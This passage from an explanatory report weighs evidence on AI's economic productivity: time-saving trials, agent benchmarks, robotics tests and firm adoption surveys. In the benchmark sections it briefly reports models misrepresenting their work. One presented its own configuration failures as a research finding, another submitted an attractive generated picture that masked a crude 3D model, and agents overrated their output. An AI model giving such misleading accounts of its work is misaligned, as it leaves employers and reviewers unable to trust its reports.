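The same problem affects counts of code. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 41 core contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of unaided work in a single day on 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.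 *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 programmers, found that autonomous agents and earlier tools together raised the number of code changes by 180 percent, but that the increase in software reaching users was much smaller.

Running several agents at once can instead make trials understate the time saved. If an agent works on a task for two hours while its user spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, the employer pays for 20 minutes of work, but a trial that records two hours will show little or no saving. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in June that chat transcripts also no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more of the work now consists of long assignments for agents. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that produces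 one has a single user prompt, which reveals very little about how long the user spent on the piece.

### The figure for the formula

The four-factor formula multiplies the saving per task by the affected share, which forecasters usually measure from the work people were paid for before they had AI. The saving should therefore be measured on that same work. It should also account for checking and failed attempts, and be averaged only over the occasions when people use AI, since diffusion already accounts for the rest. An estimate from conversations does not meet the first two requirements, so 1.6 should not be used in the formula. Even the 1.1 left after Anthropic's correction for failures is too high, because it omits most of the checking and includes work that people would not otherwise have done.

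Field trials come closer to the true saving, but they probably understate it slightly. Cui and colleagues measured the effect on all of a programmer's tasks, including those the tool hardly helped with. METR's second trial was missing some of the tasks AI helped with most. Most of the trials also used AI from 2025 or earlier, and METR reports that coding agents can now finish some software projects that would take a person days or weeks. A gain of 0.3, or 26 percent less time, is therefore a reasonable figure for 2026. A gain of 0.45, or 36 percent less time, is plausible where firms use the latest agents on suitable work. This is the upper end of the range that Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026.

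With their mid-2026 values for the affected share and diffusion, a gain of 1.6 would mean AI had already raised American TFP by about 1.3 percent. That would be much easier to notice in national statistics than the 0.3 or 0.4 percent their own range implies.

The saving should grow as AI improves. If the time people need for a task kept falling by 8 percent a year, as it did in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a saving of 0.3 in mid-2026 would grow to about 0.6 by the start of 2030. That is more than Korinek and colleagues assume in their substantial scenario and less than in their extreme one. Using 0.6 in the substantial scenario would raise the gain in TFP from about 3 percent to about 4 percent.

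## How much of a real job AI can do alone

The trials that measured time savings studied people working with AI, so employers still had to pay for their hours. If AI could do the whole job alone, the employer would pay only for computation and some oversight, and the saving would be much larger. Forecasts of explosive growth depend on this happening across most of the economy. AI can already do some very difficult work without help. On the most realistic tests it still fails more often than it succeeds, but its scores are rising quickly.

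A job is harder to automate than the individual tasks in it, as the clerk who prepares quotes for the trench-digging firm shows. Given a trench's length, depth and soil type, AI can work out a price and write a good quote. But the clerk also notices that a customer's drawing leaves out a gas pipe, phones to ask about it, and remembers that the same customer disputed the last bill. Nobody writes instructions for these parts of the job, and an AI system with general capability would have to do them without a person's help.

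Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, as "almost" an artificial general intelligence. He defines this as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls the model "jagged" because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, though simple errors and invented facts no longer explain the gaps. He notes that his definition excludes most actual jobs because it leaves out physical work and dealing with other people.

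### Small errors in long jobs

An AI system that rarely makes mistakes can still fail at most long jobs. Suppose a bid for a large contract takes 20 steps, each step depends on the one before, and AI gets each one right 95 percent of the time. The chance that the whole bid is right is:

**0.95^20 ≈ 0.36**

Nearly two bids in three would contain a mistake. With 99 percent success per step, 82 percent of the bids would be right, and getting 90 percent right would take about 99.5 percent per step. Small improvements in reliability therefore make much longer jobs possible. AI has an even chance of completing about 14 steps without a mistake at 95 percent success per step, and about 69 steps at 99 percent.

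This calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. People make mistakes and still finish their work because they notice and fix most of them. The table shows what happens if AI can do the same, starting from 95 percent success per step.

| Share of its errors that AI notices and repairs | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 60% | 8% |
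| Four in five | 82% | 37% |
| Nineteen in twenty | 95% | 78% |

Mistakes are easiest to fix when something outside the AI system exposes them. A program that crashes produces an error message, and a coding agent can keep trying until the program runs. But an excavation quote that assumes the wrong type of soil looks like any other quote, and the firm may not discover the error until the excavator hits rock.

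*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports tests of AI agents on freelance projects. The agents tended to overrate their own work, so the Center added a second agent to review each piece as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out, and the results improved.

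AI is still a lenient reviewer, however. The Center also built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted about as much of earlier models' work as human reviewers did. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of the newer GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25 percent. People had therefore rejected at least 65 percent of the work the judge accepted. The Center thinks the judge was too lenient because checking a project properly requires opening and inspecting it in professional software, which AI agents do badly. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude, which a reviewer could see only by opening the model.

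### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

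A firm can't simply hand over 27-hour assignments, because the model would fail half of them. If a fatal mistake were equally likely in every hour, the same model would reach 90 percent success only on tasks of about four hours, and 99 percent on tasks of about 23 minutes. Whether a 50 percent success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can tell a success from a failure. A programmer can run a set of tests and try again if the code fails. But if half the contracts a model drafts are wrong, a lawyer has to read every clause of each one.

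The figure also comes largely from software tasks, and METR's newest tasks have answers that METR can check. In programming, work that takes people longer is usually harder for AI, but the Center for AI Safety found that in its more varied freelance projects, AI was at least as successful on the long ones as on the short ones. AI could finish in minutes some drawing and coding projects that would take a person hours, yet it could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which skilled people do quickly. A time horizon is a good measure of progress in software, but employers in other fields can't use it to work out how many hours of work AI can take over.

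### Tests on office work

Other tests cover a wider range of office work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer, GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent and takes about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

The tasks in the *APEX Benchmarks* from Mercor, a company that hires experts to create tests and training material for AI, are closer to professional work. Its APEX-Agents benchmark tests whether AI can complete tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that would take a person several hours. The AI has to find its way around documents, spreadsheets and email as an employee would. By September 2026 the best score was 75.5 percent, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The best scores were lower in Mercor's tests of accounting (61.8 percent) and software engineering (67.6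 percent).

Scores on well-known tests can overstate how well AI handles new work. Mercor wrote new questions for BrowseComp, a public test of how well AI finds obscure information online. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.5 percent on the original test but 60.5 percent on the extended version, and GPT-6 Sol fell from 89.4 to 63.2 percent. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have seen some of the public ones during training. In either case, employers with new problems should expect results closer to the lower figures.

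Even a perfect score on such tests would not mean that AI could do the job. In GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare AI's work with that of professionals without knowing which is which, the professionals won only narrowly. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* says AI lost mainly because it formatted results badly or did not follow instructions exactly, and that it was improving fast at both. But GDPval measures individual tasks, and a job consists of many. A professor, for example, teaches, supports students and fills in annual reports. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and other tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that progress on these tests should go along with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole profession's work.

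Epoch AI tried to get around this problem by testing AI on its own employees' work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, all of which they failed, and proposed repeating such tests as AI improves. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger test from October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt with no human help.

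Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Their work met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying, so its conclusion was wrong even if most of the experiment was sound.

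In November, Epoch repeated the test with six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample. The test also understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, AI will always look unready on the tasks that remain.

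### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, has a stricter standard than Mercor's tests and a larger sample than Epoch's. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed on the online marketplace Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average cost was $633. The AI receives the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Three reviewers then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

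When the test came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Of the failures, 46 percent were of poor quality and 36 percent were incomplete, and some failed for more than one reason. Videos stopped early, and a house's design might change from one view to the next. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls had interrupted the testing, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The Center for AI Safety now gives its score as 15.8 percent.

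The score has since more than doubled. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that in November Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. AI went from completing about six of the 240 projects to about 99 in just over a year. The score has doubled roughly every three months, but it can double only once more before it nears 100 percent.

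Part of the rise came from better test conditions rather than more capable models. At first, AI could spend up to $30 on each project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. It also provided up to 24 hours, professional software and the second agent that reviewed the work. An employer could provide the same conditions, so this part of the improvement is still real.

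The larger budget also affects whether using AI saves money. If every attempt cost the full $150 and 15.8 percent succeeded, each accepted project would cost about $950, about 50 percent more than the average professional charged. If 41.3 percent succeeded at the same cost per attempt, each accepted project would cost about $360. Many attempts cost less than the limit, so these figures overstate the cost of computation. But they leave out the time someone spends checking which projects succeeded.

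The table compares the main tests of office and computer work.

| Test | Work | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software | Completing a task half the time | Tasks of up to 27 hours |
| Mercor's APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | Completing a task written with experts | 75.5% |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Research, graphics and data tools | Meeting every requirement for an employee's work | No model succeeded (65% of requirements met in October) |
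| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Work a reasonable client would accept | 41.3% |

The best model succeeds on 41 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. It would succeed on most of them if time horizons in software applied to freelance work, since more than half of the projects took people less than 27 hours. The projects are also simpler than most jobs. Scale Labs used only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and left out projects that involve talking to the client, doing physical work or waiting to see long-term results. The clerk at the trench firm does two of these things every week, phoning customers and dealing with the consequences of any bad quotes.

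### Physical work

To do much of the economy's work, AI also needs robots, which the same language models that write code can now control. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, tested several models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Hinchcliffe reports that in Anthropic's own tests with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent. Simulations leave out worn parts, poor lighting and people walking past, so real robots would probably do worse on the same tasks.

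Specialised robot models have done better at narrower work. Google DeepMind reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. Errors don't build up as they do in a 20-step bid, because dropping one part doesn't spoil the next. But if the robot failed on 4 percent of parts and handled 500 in a shift, someone would have to deal with 20 failures. A car factory also keeps parts in known places, unlike a home or a building site.

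Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which take up 34 percent of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. They can do much of the work in driving and warehouses but little of it in nursing or general repair, even under highly controlled conditions. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, the share of physical tasks robots can't do would fall from a quarter to about 15 percent in 25 years.

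The larger obstacle to automating physical work is cost. Anthropic finds that robots can compete with people on price for just 0.3 percent of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent if robot prices kept falling as they have in the past. Models that can control a robot without months of special programming could speed this up by reducing programming costs, but they would not make motors, joints and sensors cheaper. Physical work is the weakest part of the case that AI will soon be generally capable, because a robot that can do a job may still cost more than the person who does it now.

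### Whether useful gains need general capability

AI doesn't have to do a whole job to be valuable. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that AI's economic effect is concentrated in a few fields, and they expect it to become more so. For many tasks, the best models already cost more than they are worth, while a small improvement in chip design, cybersecurity or biology may be worth a great deal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

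Better AI also helps people long before it can work alone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A person was in charge in both groups, so the difference came from the better assistant.

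The best counterargument is that the time a person spends supervising AI limits the gain. Suppose a clerk needs ten hours to prepare a bid by hand, but with AI needs only two, for giving instructions, checking and correcting. The clerk can then prepare five times as many bids. If the next model works a hundred times faster but still needs two hours of the clerk's time, the number of bids doesn't change. Once AI can reliably meet the firm's standard, the clerk no longer has to spend those two hours, and only the firm's computing budget limits the number of bids. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its test scores, since work that meets 65 percent of the requirements still needs someone to find and fix every mistake. They expect much larger effects as AI reaches the full standard on more tasks.

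Whether AI must work alone depends on the forecast. The forecasts by Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs and the OECD require AI to save perhaps 25 to 40 percent of the time on suitable tasks, which it can do with a person checking the result. They could still come true if AI never became more independent than it is now. Forecasts of explosive growth assume AI workers without human supervisors, so the tests of unaided work are the important evidence for them.

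In Epoch AI's model, the economy can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. The 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index does not mean such growth is close, because the model counts tasks across the whole economy, including physical work, while the index covers only selected freelance projects. The model also assumes that firms can hand those tasks over completely. A firm that gives AI a hundred projects and cannot tell beforehand which 41 will succeed still has to pay someone to check all hundred and redo the other 59.

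## What firms must change to turn saved time into output

When AI saves an employee an hour, productivity rises only if the firm gets more output from that hour or pays for fewer hours. Buying the software is usually not enough to achieve either. The firm also has to find other work for the employee, speed up the steps before and after the one AI helps with, and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The number of firms using AI is growing quickly, but most of them use it lightly and few report a measurable gain.

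### How many firms use AI

The most representative American figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the survey. Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the figure is 32 percent when weighted by employment. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales.

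Adoption has risen since then. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's summary of the Census data, reports that 17.3 percent of businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6 percent in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. This is slightly faster than firms predicted. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December to May, between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using AI six months later. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates that adoption among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October.

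Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable because the Census Bureau has changed its survey question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment* that the figure jumped to about 18 percent when the bureau asked about any business function. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Nobody yet knows whether the new name will affect the answers.

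Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, but its data cover only customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, who are not typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of their firms used AI.

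TechInformed attributes much of the gap between such surveys to firm size. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workers, so 18 percent of firms using AI could be consistent with another survey's estimate of 78 percent, which is weighted by employment. But size cannot explain the whole gap, because weighting the Census survey by employment raises its figure only to 32 percent. The rest probably comes from differences in who was surveyed and what counted as using AI.

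Adoption is also rising in other countries. In Canada, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 19.2 percent two years later, according to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026). In the eurozone, the share of workers using AI rose from 26 to 52 percent over the same two years, according to a European Central Bank survey reported in *AI makes its way into the office* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

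All these figures are much higher than diffusion in the four-factor formula, which counts work done with AI rather than firms or people using it. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists, similarly finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The diffusion of 0.10 that Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026 is consistent with these findings. If firms employing 32 percent of workers used AI for 30 percent of the work it could help with, diffusion would be about 0.10.

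### Where a saved hour goes

Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of the time a team spends on a software project, and planning, testing, meetings and approvals take the other 70 percent. AI then makes writing code twice as fast. The time needed for the project, as a fraction of what it was, is:

**0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 2 = 0.85**

The project takes 15 percent less time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the saving would be only 30 percent. If testing code the team had not written took an extra 5 percent of the original project time, the saving would fall from 15 to 10 percent.

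The firm's gain from the 15 percent depends on what happens next. The table assumes a ten-person team that used to complete 20 projects a year.

| What happens to the free time | Projects a year | People | Projects per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team takes on more projects | 23.5 | 10 | Up 18% |
| The firm does not replace people who leave | 20 | 8.5 | Up 18% |
| The team tests its software more thoroughly | 20 | 10 | Unchanged |
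| The team works at an easier pace | 20 | 10 | Unchanged |
| Finished code waits for approval | 20 | 10 | Unchanged |

Programmers can use the time they save to work at an easier pace, which benefits them, or to test software more thoroughly. Customers gain from better testing, but official statistics miss that gain unless statisticians adjust for quality. Any extra code programmers write benefits nobody until it is approved. If a firm's lawyers and customers can approve only 20 projects a year, faster programming makes the queue for approval longer. Something like this may already be happening, since Demirer and colleagues found that AI raised the number of code changes by far more than the amount of software reaching users.

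Managers influence whether a team turns saved time into output. *Position* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), a paper on why adopting AI does not guarantee higher productivity, lists how flexible a firm's targets are among five factors that matter. An analyst who has to deliver four reports a week and gets no credit for a fifth has little reason to use the saved time to write one.

Surveys of workers suggest that some of the saved time becomes output. According to the ECB, people who use AI at work save a median of three hours a week, or nearly 8 percent of their working time. Since about half of workers use it, this comes to roughly 4 percent of all working time in the eurozone. *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, a Hürriyet Daily News article on the same survey, reports that 56 percent of users said they completed more work and 47 percent said their work was better. But these are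 workers' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be.

Most employers have not used the saved time to cut staff. In the Census survey, 2.3 percent of businesses said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Firms in the central United States told the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI was helping them produce more with the staff they had (*New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*).

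The OECD found much the same when it surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 2026. Its report, *The employment impact of AI*, concludes that few firms consider AI a major reason for job cuts. According to preliminary figures in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям*, 2026), 39 percent of employers using AI added staff over the past year and 11 percent cut staff, compared with cuts at 12 percent of employers not using AI. Among employers that cut jobs because of AI, 38 percent only paused hiring, 28 percent only laid people off, and 31 percent did both.

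A firm can slow its hiring and still grow, so asking whether it added or cut staff would miss much of the effect. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish payroll records to compare employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 percent further below trend than at other firms. The whole gap came from reduced hiring, rather than layoffs, at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in others.

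If those firms still produced as much as they would have with the extra staff, their output per worker rose by about 12 percent, far more than most executives report. Payroll records cannot show whether they produced that much. Some may have hired less because business was poor, and firms that adopted AI as early as 2023 may have been planning other changes too. These firms also employ too few people for the effect to show up in total Danish employment.

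### What firms have gained so far

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on early losses, using Census Bureau data on American factories for 2017 and 2021, before firms had access to ChatGPT. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first. They also accumulated more half-finished goods, as one would expect if AI sped up one step of production but not the next. The losses were concentrated in older businesses. About a third of the loss at older factories came from giving up structured management practices, such as tracking production against targets.

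Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster, which fits the dip and recovery of the productivity J-curve. But this comparison includes only factories that survived, not any that spent heavily on AI and closed, so it overstates the growth a firm could expect when it began using AI.

Chatbots are much cheaper to introduce than industrial AI, and their early gains and losses were both smaller. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers to payroll records. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI can help with, including programming, accounting and teaching. Those who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, but their earnings and recorded hours did not change, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Agyekum takes this as a sign that gains on single tasks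 do not carry over fully to the labour market. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because payroll records would show no change if someone did 3 percent more work in the same hours for the same pay. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were common.

A more positive study, of more than 12,000 European firms, estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent on average without reducing employment in the short run, according to a summary by Kelly Education. Medium-sized and large firms gained substantially more than small ones. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) also finds that productivity is higher where more firms use AI, especially for recognising images and automating processes. Colajanni wrote it for Eurochambres, which represents chambers of commerce. The finding is a correlation, and part of it may arise because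 productive firms buy AI sooner.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firms over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent, increase output by 0.8 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent. About half of the expected productivity gain would therefore come from producing more and half from employing fewer people. The gain amounts to a little under half a percentage point a year, well below the 1.5 points a year that Goldman Sachs forecasts once adoption is widespread.

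American executives in another survey were more positive. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that they believe AI has already raised productivity, but that the gains they can measure are smaller than the gains they perceive. The gains seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. A longer account of the survey, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, adds that most firms rent AI from outside providers and have made little capital investment of their own. Renting makes AI cheap to try, which helps explain why it has spread so quickly, but it may also mean that many firms have adopted AI without the complementary investments that would make it profitable.

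Executives' statements to investors fit this picture. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed about 490,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results, from 2000 to 2025. The share of sentences about productivity that mentioned AI rose from 1.5 percent in late 2022 to 15.6 percent in late 2025, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. About 95 percent of the sentences about AI and productivity referred to future gains, compared with 74 percent of those about productivity in general. Because executives have a strong incentive to report gains they have already made, the scarcity of such reports is better evidence of AI's effect so far than their optimism about the future.

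Several reports have found that most firms get no financial return from AI. In PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026), 56 percent of chief executives said AI had neither raised their revenue nor lowered their costs, and 12 percent said it had done both. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from a group at MIT, reported that 95 percent of organisations had no return. The evidence for this well-known figure is thin. It comes mainly from interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 managers, and it counts any project without a measurable effect as a failure.

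AI can also raise productivity without raising profits. If every accounting firm uses AI to finish tax returns faster, competition may force them all to lower their fees. Customers then get the benefit, and no firm earns a return on its software. Competition doesn't explain as much of the result of the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, who asked about productivity directly. The simplest explanation for that result is that most firms use AI too little for anyone to notice a difference. An employee who uses it for 1.5 hours a week and works 36 percent faster in that time saves less than an hour a week.

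### Conditions that better AI could ease

AI often needs a company's own records to be useful. The customer service assistant that raised output by 14 percent was trained on past chats between agents and customers, along with data on how those chats turned out, so it could suggest to new agents what the best ones tended to write. A firm without such records, or with records spread across incompatible systems, could not have copied it quickly.

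Better AI can reduce this problem by reading untidy files, writing the software that connects different systems, and learning from fewer examples. But it can't recover information that nobody wrote down. If the clerk at the trench firm remembers which customer disputed the last bill, the firm has to record that before AI can use it. Someone also has to decide which files AI can read, because a system with access to every contract and salary can reveal them to the wrong person.

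Training makes a large difference to whether people use AI. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 83 percent of workers whose employers encouraged chatbots had used them, compared with 47 percent of those whose employers did not. The study of European firms estimates that each extra percentage point of investment in staff training adds 5.9 percentage points to the productivity gain from AI, while the same investment in software and data adds 2.4. It would be unwise to expect every firm to get the same benefit by paying for training, because the estimated effect is larger than the average gain of 4 percent and firms that train their staff may be better managed in other ways.

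As AI gets easier to instruct, people will need less training in how to use it. They will still need to know enough about the work to recognise a bad answer, and the *(Im)Paired Programming* experiment suggests that experience with AI may not teach them that.

Checking is the condition that better AI could change most. Eurozone workers who used AI but did not get more done most often blamed the time it took to check and correct the results. Whether a check is worth its cost depends on a simple comparison. If the check catches every mistake, it pays when:

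**chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the check**

Suppose the clerk takes 15 minutes, at a cost of $10, to check a quote that AI has written. If a mistake would cost the firm $2,000, checking saves money as long as more than one quote in 200 contains a mistake. If AI could overlook a gas pipe and cause $1 million of damage, checking saves money as long as that would happen in more than one quote in 100,000. The same improvement in AI can therefore let firms stop checking one kind of work but not another. An advertising agency could stop checking most drafts years before an engineering firm stopped checking its drawings.

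### Conditions that depend on people and institutions

Firms often get the largest savings by changing who does what. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial with almost 106,000 women, AI rated the risk in each mammogram, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest risk. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that readings fell by 44 percent, while radiologists found 29 percent more cancers. If the clinics had given both radiologists the software but kept the old rule, each mammogram would still have needed two readings.

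AI could suggest a change like this and estimate its effects, but doctors had to agree to it, and the clinics needed a trial to find out whether it was safe. Most offices face an easier version of this problem. A department head may resist a plan that halves the department, and employees who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to explain how to do the work faster. In the OECD's survey, 16 percent of workers were seriously worried about losing their job to AI within a year, twice the share who knew of any such cuts at their own employer. A more capable model might strengthen this resistance.

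Legal responsibility also stays with people and companies, however good AI becomes. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he sued, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

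An AI system cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so a customer who suffers a loss will pursue the firm that used it. Fewer mistakes would reduce the cost of this liability, and insurers might cover it once they had enough records to set a price. That would be enough for many firms. But where the law requires a named professional to sign, such as a doctor, engineer or auditor, that person still has to spend enough time on the work to justify the signature, unless legislators change the rule.

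Some uses of AI need a regulator's permission. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

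The stages have very different effects on productivity. Suppose an ordinary visit takes a doctor 15 minutes, reviewing a prescription takes three, and 400 patients a week use the service. Without AI, the visits would take 100 hours of a doctor's time. If a doctor instead reviews every prescription, the total is 20 hours whether the review comes before or after the patient gets the medicine, though reviewing afterwards spares the patient a wait. If the doctor checks only a sample of 20 prescriptions, the total falls to one hour. Most of the possible saving comes from replacing the visit, but checking only a sample is what would let a single doctor supervise thousands of patients.

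Even with better AI, Nolla could not have skipped the first 500 patients, because the state wants evidence from real prescriptions. But a busy service would reach 500 patients in a week or two, so testing in stages need not delay adoption for long. The delay is likely to be much longer for treatments whose harm appears only after months or years, and for companies that have to repeat the process in every state. Utah also chose a case in which mistakes are usually mild and easy to reverse. It already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Neither permission is strong evidence of how soon a regulator would let AI diagnose a persistent cough.

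## How work that AI cannot do limits the gains

Even if firms reorganise and regulators cooperate, people will still have to do some of the work. If other work depends on what they do, their part becomes a bottleneck. A building company that can design any number of houses can sell only as many as its builders put up. Bottlenecks barely affect forecasts in which AI adds a few percent to output, but they greatly affect forecasts in which it multiplies output.

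### Designing and building a house

Suppose ten people produce ten houses a year. Five of them design and five build, and AI then takes over all the design work. If every house needs one design and a fixed amount of building work, the five builders still finish ten houses a year, however many designs AI produces. Output rises only if the designers retrain as builders, in which case the ten builders can finish 20 houses a year.

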